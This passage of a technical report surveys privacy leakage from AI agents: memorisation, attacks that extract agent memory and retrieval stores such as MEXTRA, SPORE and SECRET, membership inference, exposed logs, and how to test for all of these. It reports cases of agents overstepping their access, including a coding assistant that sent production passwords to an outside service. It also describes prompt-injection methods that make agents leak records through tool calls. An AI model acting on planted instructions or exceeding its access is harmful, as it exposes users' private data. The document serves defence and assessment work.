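Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for functions, short self-contained pieces of a program, that a model had memorised in this sense. They built on the idea of counterfactual memorisation, which means that a model trained on a record reproduces it while an otherwise identical model trained without it does not. Functional memorisation replaces matching text with matching behaviour and has three conditions:

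- The model's version behaves like the original. Here, it had to give the same results on at least 80% of test inputs.
- Its text is substantially different, with a BLEU score below 75 out of 100.
- A reference model that hasn't trained on the function doesn't produce an equivalent version.

The researchers gave four models the opening line of each function and some of the code before it. A coding agent then ran the original and the models' versions on about ten inputs and compared the results. Depending on the model and programming language, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. In one case, OLMo 3 32B reproduced values that the original author had hard-coded for specific cities. Its code was completely restructured, with a BLEU score of 26. The reference model's version matched the original's results on none of the inputs.

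For this model, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged, so a company that audits a coding model only for copied text would miss most of the leaked logic. Two thirds of the functions with closely matching text didn't behave the same way.

The third condition is weaker than it sounds. Training a second large model with one function left out of its data is too expensive, so Meeus and colleagues used earlier versions of the same models as references. The later versions had also been trained on much other data and may have been better at programming, which could explain some of the matches. The most convincing matches contain unusual hard-coded values, because programming skill alone wouldn't produce them.

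Running the code takes two to five minutes per function. Using a language model as a judge is faster, and the best one found 68% of the equivalent functions at a 1% false-positive rate. Only about 2% of the functions in that test were equivalent, so roughly 42% of the functions it flagged as equivalent would not be.

Removing identical copies from the training data would probably not prevent this kind of leak. Python functions that OLMo 3 32B reproduced only in behaviour had an average of 83 near-duplicates in the data that were similar in meaning but not in wording, compared with about 14 for functions it did not reproduce.

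### What each level of access can establish

| Who is testing | What they can do | What they can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who sees only answers | Prompt for a text and for matched controls | That the model has memorised a long text it reproduces | Everything about texts it does not reproduce |
| An auditor with the weights | Calculate exact probabilities and compare them with a reference model | Memorisation too weak to extract, and often the use of a whole collection | Most single records that the model saw once |
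| The developer, who has the data | Search the data, plant canaries and train with and without a record | Whether a record was in the data, and its effect on the model | Leaks that the chosen tests do not bring out |

An outsider's best evidence is that the agent can reproduce a long, unusual passage. If Ruth gives the support agent the opening of her email and it continues with the rest, she has good reason to think it holds a copy, provided it doesn't also reproduce the rest of emails she has made up. To rule out the search store as the source, she would have to test the model without the agent's tools. Some services also reveal token probabilities, which an outsider can use to try the loss attack or Min-K%, but the results are close to chance for a text that appeared only once in training.

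An auditor who has the model's weights can measure probabilities as small as 10⁻²⁰, which are too small to detect by prompting. The auditor's main difficulty is finding good comparisons. If the company fine-tuned a public model, the original can serve as the reference. For control texts, the auditor needs support emails that date from the same period but weren't used in training, and usually has to take the company's word that they weren't. Later training doesn't necessarily remove the evidence. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 89% of the average effect survived the steps that turn a base model into a chatbot, although single documents became harder to identify.

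The developer can check whether the record was in the training data without any attack, by searching the training files for "14 Calder Street". The search has to allow for other spellings and for summaries that mention the address in passing. To learn how her email changed the model, the company could train it several times with the email and several times without, to average out the effect of random seeds. This is affordable for a small fine-tuned model but not for the large base model, where planting canaries before training is the practical substitute.

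## Leakage through an agent's memory, retrieval and tools

Once an agent has retrieved Ruth's email, the full text is in its prompt, so an attacker who can influence the agent at that moment does not need to invert a vector or search the model's weights. The agent can leak the text in its answer or in the arguments of a tool call, which are the values it passes to outside software, such as the address it sends to a courier's booking service.

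### Asking a shared memory for its records

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA, an attack on agents that save past requests and look up similar ones as worked examples. The researchers tested it on EHRAgent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, and RAP, which buys products on a simulated shopping site. Both ran on GPT-4o with 200 past requests in memory. EHRAgent's requests came from a set of questions about the hospital database MIMIC-III, and many identified a patient by number.

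The attacker could only type requests, like any other user. A language model wrote 30 versions of a prompt that asked for the retrieved examples in a form that suited the agent's normal output. The attack recovered 50 of the 200 stored requests from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP. Specifying a suitable output form mattered most for RAP, which produces web actions instead of free text. Prompts that didn't do this recovered only six of RAP's stored requests.

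Refusals did little to limit the leak, since the agents output nearly everything they retrieved. EHRAgent retrieves four records per prompt, so 30 prompts could have retrieved 120 different records, but they retrieved only 55 because many prompts returned the same ones. RAP retrieves three per prompt, and its 30 prompts retrieved 27 different records out of a possible 90.

The way an agent searches its memory therefore has a large effect on how much it leaks. EHRAgent ranks records by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another, while RAP uses cosine similarity between embeddings. Switching EHRAgent to cosine similarity with RAP's embedding model reduced the number of leaked requests from 50 to 20, and switching RAP to edit distance raised it from 26 to 46. Cosine similarity probably leaks less because 30 prompts with the same meaning have similar embeddings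 even if their wording and length differ. Returning more records per search also increased the leakage.

A larger memory leaked more requests in total but a smaller share of them. When EHRAgent used edit distance for retrieval, it leaked 31 of 50 stored requests (62%) and 59 of 500 (12%). After an attack on the larger memory, the company would have more people to notify, but each customer would be less likely to be affected.

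Both agents kept every user's requests in one memory, and the paper acknowledges that giving each user a separate memory would limit the attack. The same prompts would then return only the attacker's own requests. The results apply to agents that share one memory across users, such as a support agent that looks up how it handled other customers' complaints.

### Reaching a separate memory through a tool

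Keeping users' memories separate does not protect a user whose own agent sends records to someone else. In *Isolated but Exposed*, the attacker runs a tool that the victim's agent uses, such as a weather service. The attack, called SPORE, works because an agent treats a tool's reply as new input, searches its long-term memory for related records, and may include what it finds in its next call to the tool.

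In a simple version of the attack, each reply contains both a search topic and an instruction to send back records. This works poorly because the instruction becomes part of the search query and pulls every search towards the same records. SPORE sends the instruction only once, and the instruction stays in the agent's short-term memory, which holds the current conversation. Later replies contain only topics, which the attacker chooses to find records that earlier searches missed. Before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, SPORE can also leave an instruction in memory to restart the process later.

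The researchers filled a victim's memory with 200 medical consultations from a public dataset and measured the share that reached the tool.

| Requests that used the malicious tool | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (200 in the test) | 80.0% | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| 20, with the attack continuing in each conversation | 47.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |
| 5, with the attack continuing in each conversation | 25.0% | 30.0% | 25.5% |
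| 1, with the attack continuing in that conversation | 14.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| 1, with an instruction saved in long-term memory | 76.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% |

The best earlier method, adapted to work through a tool, recovered 30.0% from GPT-5-mini with unlimited use. The last row is the most worrying because the victim used the tool only once. But the victim then asked 200 routine questions on a topic chosen to bring the saved instruction back into the prompt. The attack still recovered 42.0% when the questions were largely unrelated to that topic.

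Some victims would notice that something was wrong, because with unlimited use the GPT-5-mini agent properly answered only 61.5% of requests during the attack. The attack with a saved instruction was harder to spot on Gemini, where 98.0% of requests got a proper answer.

SPORE also recovered between 29.5% and 67.5% of the researchers' own test records on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents. The rate depended on the platform and on how the attack persisted. A tool that requires users to log in could also link each stolen record to a named account.

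An agent can send private text to an outside service without any attacker. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case, observed by the security vendor NordLayer, in which a coding assistant needed one access token from a configuration file. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents, including production passwords, to an external AI service. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026), Chris Latimer, who runs the agent-memory company Vectorize, reports finding that coding agents had saved API keys (passwords that software uses) and sensitive documents in long-term memory as plain text. NordLayer and Vectorize both sell products for such problems, and neither account shows how common the problems are.

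### Copying a document store through questions

Document stores have the same weakness as shared memories, and they usually hold far more text. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes attacks on a target chosen in advance from attacks that try to collect as much unknown material as possible. The second kind works only if the queries keep reaching new documents and the answers repeat what the search found.

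*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SECRET, an attack that extracts documents from the store a model retrieves from. It alternates between random topics, to reach new areas of the store, and variations on documents it has already found. SECRET extracted 35% of the data from a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while earlier attacks extracted none. A document counted as extracted if the output was nearly identical to it, which is a stricter standard than a judge's opinion that something leaked. The four language models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

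*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compares six attacks on stores of medical conversations, company emails, fiction and encyclopedia entries. Its retrieval score is the number of distinct records an attack reached divided by the total number its searches returned, so it measures how little an attack repeats itself. If ten queries return three records each and 15 of the 30 are distinct, the score is 50%, even if the store holds 10,000 records and the attack reached only 0.15% of them.

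One defence in the benchmark is a similarity threshold, which discards records that do not match the query closely enough. The table shows its effect on four of the attacks.

| Attack | How it chooses queries | Score without a defence | Score with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | Aims for embeddings far from those of text already found | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| R-EB | Aims for the embeddings of random outside sentences | 56.9% | 28.7% |
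| CopyBreak | Alternates between distant topics and text near earlier finds | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Asks ordinary-looking questions about likely topics | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The threshold sharply reduced the scores of DGEA and R-EB, whose queries resembled nothing in the store. IKEA's score rose, though it probably didn't obtain more records. A threshold reduces the number of records returned, so the score goes up if most of the discarded ones were repeats. Raising the threshold to 0.5 or more stopped nearly all the attacks, but the system then missed many of the documents honest users needed.

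IKEA also evaded defences that look for suspicious requests. A language model that screened queries blocked most of the other attacks, which openly asked for the retrieved text, but not IKEA's questions. An instruction to withhold sensitive content also failed to stop IKEA. Telling the model to summarise reduced copying in every attack, though a summary of Ruth's email could still include her address. However, IKEA mostly gets paraphrases of the retrieved text.

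The format of the store also affected how much leaked. Attacks extracted the least private information per token from fixed-length chunks, which break up the text and repeat parts of it, and the most from stores that reduce text to short facts, such as "Ruth Pell, lives at, 14 Calder Street". If a company extracts facts like these to improve its search, an attacker no longer has to pick them out of the original text.

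### Testing whether a store holds a document

Membership inference on a document store is a test of whether a particular document is in it. Unlike the tests for training data, it relies on evidence in the agent's answers that the search found the document. The attacker must already have the document or know much of what it says, but the fact that it is in the store can itself be sensitive. Ruth could use the same test to check whether the company had really deleted her email.

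Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, introduced an attack called MEntA that asks five detailed questions about different parts of a document. Each question starts with a short summary, which helps the search find the document if it is there. A separate model then checks whether any statement in the answer follows from the document. The score is

score = (answers with a supported statement − refusals) / number of questions

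If the agent gives supported details about Ruth's email in four answers and replies "I don't know" to the fifth question, the score is (4 − 1) / 5, or 0.6. If it gives a supported detail in only one answer and replies "I don't know" to the other four questions, the score is −0.6. The attacker chooses a cut-off between members and non-members using documents whose membership status is known.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack on three public collections of scientific and medical documents, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members in each. The best AUC was 0.991. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack identified between 30.6% and 90.6% of members, depending on the collection and the language model. Without retrieval, the AUC fell to about 0.5, so the summaries in the questions did not reveal the answers.

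Even at the best of these rates, a broad search would produce many false alarms. If one in 1,000 candidate documents were in the store, only about 8% of the flagged documents would be in it. The attack is much more useful to someone who has good reason to suspect that a particular document is present.

Support emails may be harder to test than scientific papers because many describe the same problem. A question about Ruth's cracked pump could retrieve another customer's complaint and produce an answer that also fits her email. *DCMI* (2025) identifies such near matches as a source of error in these attacks. Questions about her address or operation date would better distinguish her email from the others.

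Avoiding direct quotation does not solve the problem, because an attacker can infer a document's presence from answers that contain none of its wording (*E-MIA*, 2026). Detecting the attack is also difficult. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-4 recognised about 6% of MEntA's queries on two collections and 26% on the third. A detector called Mirabel, which looks for queries unusually close to one document, caught 45% to 99%. It also flagged 52% to 88% of ordinary queries, since honest users ask about particular documents too.

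Changing how the system answers may work better in some settings. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, studied systems that retrieve worked examples for the prompt. Ensemble prompting, which combines answers from several prompts, substantially reduced leakage under one of their two attacks. For MEntA, adding random noise to answer generation lowered the AUC only from 0.989 to 0.913 on one collection.

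### How text outlives its deletion

Whenever an agent uses a record, it can copy that record into its memory and logs. If nine answers to employees include Ruth's address, deleting her email leaves nine copies of the address in the logs.

If the company has also fine-tuned a model on the logs, repeated copies of the address make the model more likely to have memorised it. Deleting the email does not change the model either.

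Each copy can also be easier to access than the one before. The company may have restricted the email to the support team but let engineers read the logs. Once the address is in the model's weights, there is no separate record that a permission check could protect. A model trained on many customers' conversations can therefore reveal text from one customer's memory in another customer's chat, even if the memories are stored separately.

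The email can also survive in less obvious forms. Its vector may remain on the disk after the database marks it as deleted, and a summary may keep the important facts. In the *Isolated but Exposed* experiments, SPORE recovered 55.0% of records from a memory system that summarises and filters what it retrieves, compared with 80.0% from a simpler one. Much of the content remained in the recovered text, although its similarity to the original was 0.82 instead of 1.00.

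A summary that remains after its source is deleted can lead to new copies of the data. If the agent retrieves the note "Ruth Pell, insulin pump user, operation 9 March" a month after the company deleted her email, the note enters a new prompt and a new log. An extraction attack also creates a new copy, because the stolen records appear in the log of the attacker's conversation.

Researchers have studied these steps separately, but there seems to be no published case that follows one person's record from retrieval through the logs into a fine-tuned model and then into that model's output. The complete loop is a plausible risk, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

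A company could log the identifier of each retrieved record instead of its text. Deleting the record would then leave no copy of its text in the log, provided that the software also masked any details the agent repeated in its answer. But investigators could no longer see exactly what the agent had read before an incident.

### Exposed stores and logs

The best-documented incident involves Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent run by the security company CodeWall found 22 access points that required no login. One had a flaw that let outsiders send commands to the database. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, in under two hours the agent gained access to 46.5 million chat messages in plain text and 3.68 million document chunks used for retrieval. Traefik, a software vendor, reports that the agent also gained access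 to more than 266,000 vector stores.

These figures come from CodeWall, and accounts of them differ. Wharton lists 728,000 confidential files, while the AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) mentions only file names. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Lilli* page. McKinsey also said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data.

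Some chat logs leaked from 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, contained home addresses and birth dates. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that an open storage folder held more than 144,000 chat logs and over 26,000 archives of conversation data, including summaries. Some of the logs came from a manufacturer's customer support chatbot, much like the one Ruth wrote to. Cybernews found the folder in early August 2026, and it stayed open for about another month, according to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. It is unknown whether anyone else copied the files.

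Agents' own messages have leaked too. In early 2026, the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left its database open to anyone. Padmanabhan (2026) reports in *Moltbook left its production database open, exposing millions of AI agent records* that about 4,000 private conversations were readable and that some contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* describes a survey of apps built with the AI coding platform Lovable. Researchers found a property company's database that let anyone read AI-written summaries of internal emails without access to the mailbox.

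There is less evidence about vector databases themselves. BetaNews' *Publicly available GenAI development apps open to exploitation* (2024) describes 30 unprotected servers that held company emails, customer details and other private data. UpGuard, a security company, examined 406 open installations of the vector database Chroma and found that most contained little of interest, though some appeared to supply data to real chatbots. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) warned of a flaw that could let outsiders run their own code on exposed Chroma servers, but such a warning isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

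Security researchers discovered most of these exposures, and the reports do not establish that criminals took the data. None of the reports describes anyone inverting an embedding or using an attack like MEXTRA or SPORE. Most of the known cases happened because systems lacked logins or access rules. Readable text was stored in the same place as the embeddings, so an intruder would have had little reason to try a harder attack.

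### Where the remedies fall short

A permission check before retrieval is the strongest remedy for most of these leaks, because an agent cannot repeat a record that never enters its prompt. It protects against both cleverly worded requests and membership tests. But the check has to use the rights of the person asking. If it uses the agent's own rights, which are often much broader, an outsider can use the agent to reach records they aren't allowed to see.

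Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated this problem on ServiceNow, a platform for handling support tickets. In AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, Costello describes planting an instruction in one ticket that asked for data from another person's ticket. The agent that read the instruction called on other agents, including one that could read customer records and another that could send email. ServiceNow said the system was working as designed, but it updated its documentation and warned customers. This was a test, not an attack on real users. Controlled measurements of permission checks in agents are hard to find.

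An access check on one route also does not protect the others. In a second case from NordLayer, an employee's assistant could not open internal pages through the company's approved connection. The employee asked whether a new access token would work instead, and the token worked. Summaries can similarly expose restricted content if the software does not copy the original document's restrictions to them.

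Separate memories stop one user from searching another's records, but SPORE shows that tools need matching limits. *Isolated but Exposed* proposes classifying records by sensitivity and letting each tool receive only the kinds it needs. A courier's tool could then get Ruth's address but not her operation date. The paper does not test this. Such limits should hold up better than a written instruction because ordinary software would enforce them, whatever the agent had read. They would not stop a dishonest courier from keeping the address, and would be hard to apply to a tool that accepts free text.

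Two defences that depend on language models lowered SPORE's recovery rate in tests. Instructions forbidding the agent to send private data reduced it from 80.0% to 32.5%, which would still expose 65 records in a memory of 200. A filter that looked for hidden commands in the tool's replies reduced it only to 54.0%.

A check on the agent's final answer would miss SPORE, because the records leave in tool calls before the agent replies. The company would also have to check every tool argument, and a filter that compares text with stored records could still miss a paraphrase.

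Removing names and other identifiers before saving a memory would limit the damage when other defences fail. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* suggests this but warns that it may make the records less useful as examples. This loss of usefulness would probably be small for an agent that only needs to remember how it solved a type of problem, but the method would not work for an agent that has to remember the details an attacker wants, such as a customer's address.

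## Assessing the risks in an agent's architecture

Each remedy protects only some of the places where an agent keeps private text, so a company has to find out which of its stores leak before it can decide what to fix. Many companies start from a published list of risks. These lists help a team remember components it might overlook, but few explain how to test whether a particular system leaks.

### What the published lists cover

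The best-known list of risks is OWASP's top ten for applications built on language models. Its entry *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers five risks: embedding inversion, unauthorised access, leaks between groups that share a database, data poisoning and unwanted changes in a model's behaviour. The entry has one sentence on inversion, a warning that attackers can recover significant amounts of the source text. It cites the word-list method from 2020 and GEIA as evidence, but not Vec2Text, which recovers far more.

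In this entry, OWASP recommends access controls inside the vector store, checks on where data comes from, sensitivity labels on combined data, and detailed search logs that nobody can alter. None of these measures makes a stolen vector harder to invert, and the entry contains no test. The advice on logs also conflicts with deletion. If an unalterable log holds the retrieved text, the company can't remove Ruth's address from it when she asks.

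Training data leakage comes under a different entry, on sensitive information disclosure. According to PurpleSec's *Model inversion*, the 2025 version covers personal details that emerge in conversation, proprietary algorithms, and confidential text used in training.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August. It kept all ten categories but changed the order of eight, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains. Sensitive information disclosure stayed second. Vector and embedding weaknesses fell from eighth to ninth but kept the same scope, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. "System prompt leakage" became "hidden context exposure" and now covers any text that users aren't meant to see but an attacker can read back, which seems to include a memory note in the agent's prompt. OWASP's announcement (2026) confirms the new rankings, in which excessive agency,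 the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose to third.

This edition is also the first to compare the experts' ranking with a large body of incident data. According to Invicti, the data include 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Ninth place is still weak evidence that inversion is rare, because a thief inverts stolen vectors on a private computer, where nobody would notice anything to report.

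OWASP's separate top ten for agentic applications, released in December 2025, has no heading for inversion or training data leakage. The closest entries are tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and memory and context poisoning, which is mainly about planting false memories rather than reading what is stored. A company that used only this list could easily miss both risks.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has separate tests for sensitive data leaks, training data exposure, membership inference, inversion attacks and embedding manipulation. The inversion test is grouped with the model tests, so it probably covers reconstructing training data from a model's outputs, which is the older meaning of "inversion".

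MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques last revised in July 2026, uses "inversion" in that older sense. Its entry "Invert AI Model" describes reconstructing training data from the confidence scores a model returns. Other entries cover membership inference and "LLM Data Leakage", in which an attacker's prompts draw out training data, connected documents or other users' information. MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, links attacks to countermeasures through the files, databases and other objects that both involve. It does not yet list any such objects for "Invert AI Model" or "LLM Data Leakage", so a defender who looks up either attack there finds no suggested countermeasure.

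NIST, the US standards agency, defines these attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. PurpleSec lists five privacy attacks from the taxonomy's March 2025 edition: data reconstruction, membership inference, training data extraction, attribute inference (working out a fact about a person) and property inference (working out a fact about the whole dataset). In its *Generative AI Profile* (2024), NIST also asks organisations to attack their own systems to see whether those systems output training data or reveal whose data they were trained on. The profile doesn't specify how many attempts to make or what result counts as a pass.

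FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, gives the most direct warning about vectors. Its *Embedding inversion and membership inference on the vector store* names both attacks as threats to multi-agent systems and links them to a control for classifying data by sensitivity.

| List | Recovering text from vectors | Training data leakage | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP top ten | Named, in the entry on vectors | Part of sensitive information disclosure | Warnings and controls |
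| OWASP agentic top ten | No heading | No heading | Warnings and controls |
| OWASP *AI Testing Guide* | No test with that title | Several tests | Tests |
| MITRE *ATLAS* | "Invert AI Model" is a different attack | Named | Descriptions of attacks |
| NIST | Data reconstruction in general | Named | Definitions and a request to test |
| FINOS entry on vector stores | Named | Outside its scope | A warning and related controls |

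OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. It can help a company show an auditor which control is supposed to deal with embedding inversion, but the company has to attack its own system to find out whether that control works.

### Finding every copy and every reader

The assessment starts with a list of the agent's data stores. Mu and colleagues sort threats to RAG into three stages: building the vector database, retrieving from it, and generating the answer. This works for a search system but leaves no obvious place for an agent's logs, fine-tuned weights or tool calls. FINOS's *Information Leaked to Vector Store* covers more, treating embeddings, prompt logs and caches as derived data that can expose the original. OWASP advises treating a retrieval store, including its embeddings, the same way as training data.

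A team can find most of the copies by following one invented customer. Testers at the device company could send the support agent a complaint from Odile Marrack of 77 Fennimore Rise, let the agent handle it as usual, and search every system for "Fennimore" a week later. They should expect to find it in the mailbox, the chunk, a memory note, the prompt log and the courier's booking, and perhaps in a file set aside for fine-tuning. A text search can't find a vector, so the testers would also embed the email again and look for stored vectors with a cosine similarity of almost 1. They would repeat both searches in backups and test databases.

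For each copy, the team records how many people the store describes and how far back its data goes. The count includes anyone the emails mention. For example, Ruth may have named her surgeon, who has never dealt with the company and doesn't know that it holds the name.

The next entry records who can read the copy. Written policies are a poor guide to this, so testers should log in under each role and check what they can open. The entry should also include the agent, whose account may have wider rights than any employee's. PurpleSec quotes IBM's finding that 97% of organisations that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked access controls for AI.

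An assessment can easily overlook people who can see similarity scores but not vectors. FINOS's *Embedding Extraction and Model Inversion* warns that attackers may reconstruct data by probing a similarity search. If the service accepts vectors as queries and returns exact scores, an attacker can work out a stored vector with simple arithmetic. Ruth's vector (2, 2, 1), scaled to length 1, is about (0.67, 0.67, 0.33). The query (1, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with it, which is the vector's first number. The queries (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) return the other two. A vector of 1,024 numbers would take 1,024 queries, provided the service returned that record's score each time. The attacker could then use any of the inversion attacks on the recovered vector. Leaving scores out of the results would block this method.

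### Matching access to an attack

Once the team knows who can read a store, it can look for an attack that works with that access. For a vector store, an attack's success depends mainly on the length of the stored texts and on whether the attacker can query the embedding model. The ratings below draw on published attack results. "High" means an attacker could probably recover names or addresses, "medium" means the subject and some details, and "low" means little of use.

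| Stored with the vectors | Attacker's access to the embedding model | Likely result | Starting rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text | Not needed | The attacker reads the text | High |
| No text; vectors of 12-token notes | Can query it freely | Many names and numbers, using Vec2Text | High |
| No text; vectors of 800-token chunks | Can query it freely | The subject and perhaps some names | Medium |
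| No text; vectors of 12-token notes | Cannot query it, but has 1,000 matching texts | The subject and a few details, using ALGEN | Medium |
| No text; 5,000 vectors of notes | Cannot query it and has no matching texts | Little, because translation between models needs more vectors | Low |

One database can therefore have two risk ratings. Its email chunks might rate medium and its memory notes high, although both use the same embedding model and are stored on the same server. Splitting the email chunks into single sentences to improve search would move their rating closer to high.

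Changing the embedding model affects the rating mostly by changing whether attackers can query the model. They can query a commercial or downloadable model, but not one that the company trained itself and keeps private, unless someone steals it. A lightly fine-tuned version of a public model should probably not count as private, since the public version may produce similar vectors.

Switching to a commercial model with a lower published inversion rate would not justify lowering the rating, because the models might rank differently under another attack. The rates from Elaasar and Lopes also don't cover attackers who send chosen inputs to the company's own retrieval system.

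### Planting records and counting what comes back

The starting rating is a guess based on other people's data. The team can replace it with a measurement by planting invented records in its own system and trying to recover them, as developers do with canaries in training data. The planted records should match real ones in length and in the kinds and order of details they contain. If a real note reads "Ruth Pell, insulin pump user, operation 9 March", a planted one should also give a name, a device and a date. Random strings would be harder to reconstruct than ordinary names and would make the store look safer than it is.

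The testers choose the values at random and count each recovered detail separately. To measure how often details match by chance, they also compare each reconstruction with a different planted record. If 3% of reconstructions contain the operation month of an unrelated customer, then a 5% recovery rate for months is only two percentage points above chance.

The number of planted records limits what a clean result can show. If an attack recovers none of n records, the highest true recovery rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

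1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack recovers none of the planted records in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 9.5% with 30 records and 1.0% with 300. A company with 20,000 notes that recovers nothing from 300 planted ones therefore can't rule out that the same attack would work on about 200 of the real notes.

A serious test also costs money, since training an inverter for a commercial embedding model took Elaasar and Lopes over 300 hours of GPU time. A small company could rent that much, but it might reasonably start with attacks that need no training, such as asking the agent for another customer's address.

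### One support agent, component by component

Suppose the device company's agent has 20,000 memory notes and 60,000 email chunks. The text is on a separate, encrypted machine, so a thief who copies the vector store gets only the vectors. The embedding model is commercial. The company fine-tuned its language model in the spring and lets the agent book deliveries through a courier's tool. Before running any tests, the team sets the pass thresholds below, because it's tempting to relax a threshold after seeing the result.

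| Component | Attacker | Test | Pass threshold | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector store | A thief with the vectors and an account with the embedding provider | Train inverters on texts of matching length and attack 300 planted notes and 300 planted chunks | No reconstruction gives a full name with another correct detail | A better attack on the same stolen copy |
| User memory | Another customer using the chat | Make 300 requests for memories planted in other accounts, including MEXTRA-style requests for past examples | No text from another account enters the prompt | The operator, an intruder, or a mistake in a later release |
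| Fine-tuned model | A user of the agent, or a contractor with the weights | Plant 300 addresses before training: 100 once, 100 five times and 100 ten times. Sample 100 answers for each, with tools and memory off | No address comes out, and median exposure stays below 1.5 bits at each level | A prompt nobody tried, or later training that revives the text |
| Logs | An engineer, or an intruder with an engineer's account | Search all logs and backups for planted details after normal use, and again 30 days after deletion | Nothing outside the support team's logs, and nothing anywhere after 30 days | Paraphrases that a text search misses |
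| Tools | A dishonest courier | Replace the courier's tool with a test version that asks for other records, as SPORE does, over 200 requests | Only the address for the current order leaves | The courier keeps addresses it received properly |

The user memory test checks the prompt as well as the answer, because the agent might retrieve another customer's note without repeating it and would then pass a test of answers alone. The test of the fine-tuned model turns off tools and memory to rule out retrieval. Its threshold of 1.5 bits is slightly above the roughly 1 bit expected without memorisation.

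The table uses two kinds of threshold. A permission check is ordinary software that should give the same result every time, so a single failure means the check is broken, even if the other 299 trials pass. Inversion and extraction succeed only some of the time, so their test results are estimates. The fine-tuning test has 100 addresses at each level, so even if none are extracted, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

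Suppose the first round has these results. The agent passes the memory test. The inverter recovers a full name with a correct device or date from 12 of the 300 planted notes and from none of the chunks. The model reproduces seven of the 100 addresses that appeared ten times, and none of the others. A debugging log, open to all engineers, contains every planted address. In 200 bookings, the agent twice puts an operation date in the courier's "delivery notes" field.

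The harm from each failure depends on how many people it affects and what the attacker learns. A 4% recovery rate over 20,000 notes would expose about 800 of them, though with sampling error the number could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,400. Each of those notes connects a named person with a medical device. The log exposes everyone's data in full to anyone with an engineer's account. The average harm can also understate the worst case, because a leaked address is a nuisance for most customers but could endanger someone who moved to get away from a violent partner.

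The company should probably fix the log first, because it affects the most people, takes no skill to read, and can store record identifiers instead of text. The courier's tool comes next, and the company can replace its free-text field with a short list of fixed options. To fix the model, the company would remove repeated addresses from the training data and retrain it.

Adding noise to the memory notes' vectors would stop a careless thief but not one who trains an inverter to handle noise. The notes may not need vectors at all, because the agent usually knows which customer it is talking to and can look up that customer's notes by account number. Deleting the vectors removes the risk of inversion, as long as the company also clears them from backups and from records that the database has only marked as deleted. Employees could then no longer search all the notes by meaning.

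The second round has to use new planted records, because values from the first may survive in a backup or an old log and look like new leaks. The company also needs to repeat the affected tests whenever it changes the embedding model or chunk length, adds a tool, or fine-tunes the model again. A newly published attack is another reason to test, even if the system has not changed.

### Why a single severity score misleads

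Security teams often reduce a finding to one number so that they can compare it with others. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how hard it is to exploit and how much damage it does. Suppose anyone on the internet can download the company's vectors without logging in. Under CVSS version 3.1, an assessor who regards the vectors as readable text would rate the loss of confidentiality "high", for a base score of 7.5. An assessor who thinks they reveal only fragments would rate it "low", for a score of 5.3. The scores differ only because the assessors made different, untested assumptions about how much text inversion can recover. The base score also doesn't depend on how many customers have data in the vector store.

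OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI. Version 0.8, from March 2026, extends CVSS 4.0, according to the reference page *OWASP*. Whatever it adds for agents, an assessor still has to estimate how much text an attacker could recover.

That estimate varies widely with the type of text, the number of correction rounds the tester can run, and the length of the texts used to train the inverter. A tester who chooses the training data carelessly could rate a high risk as low.

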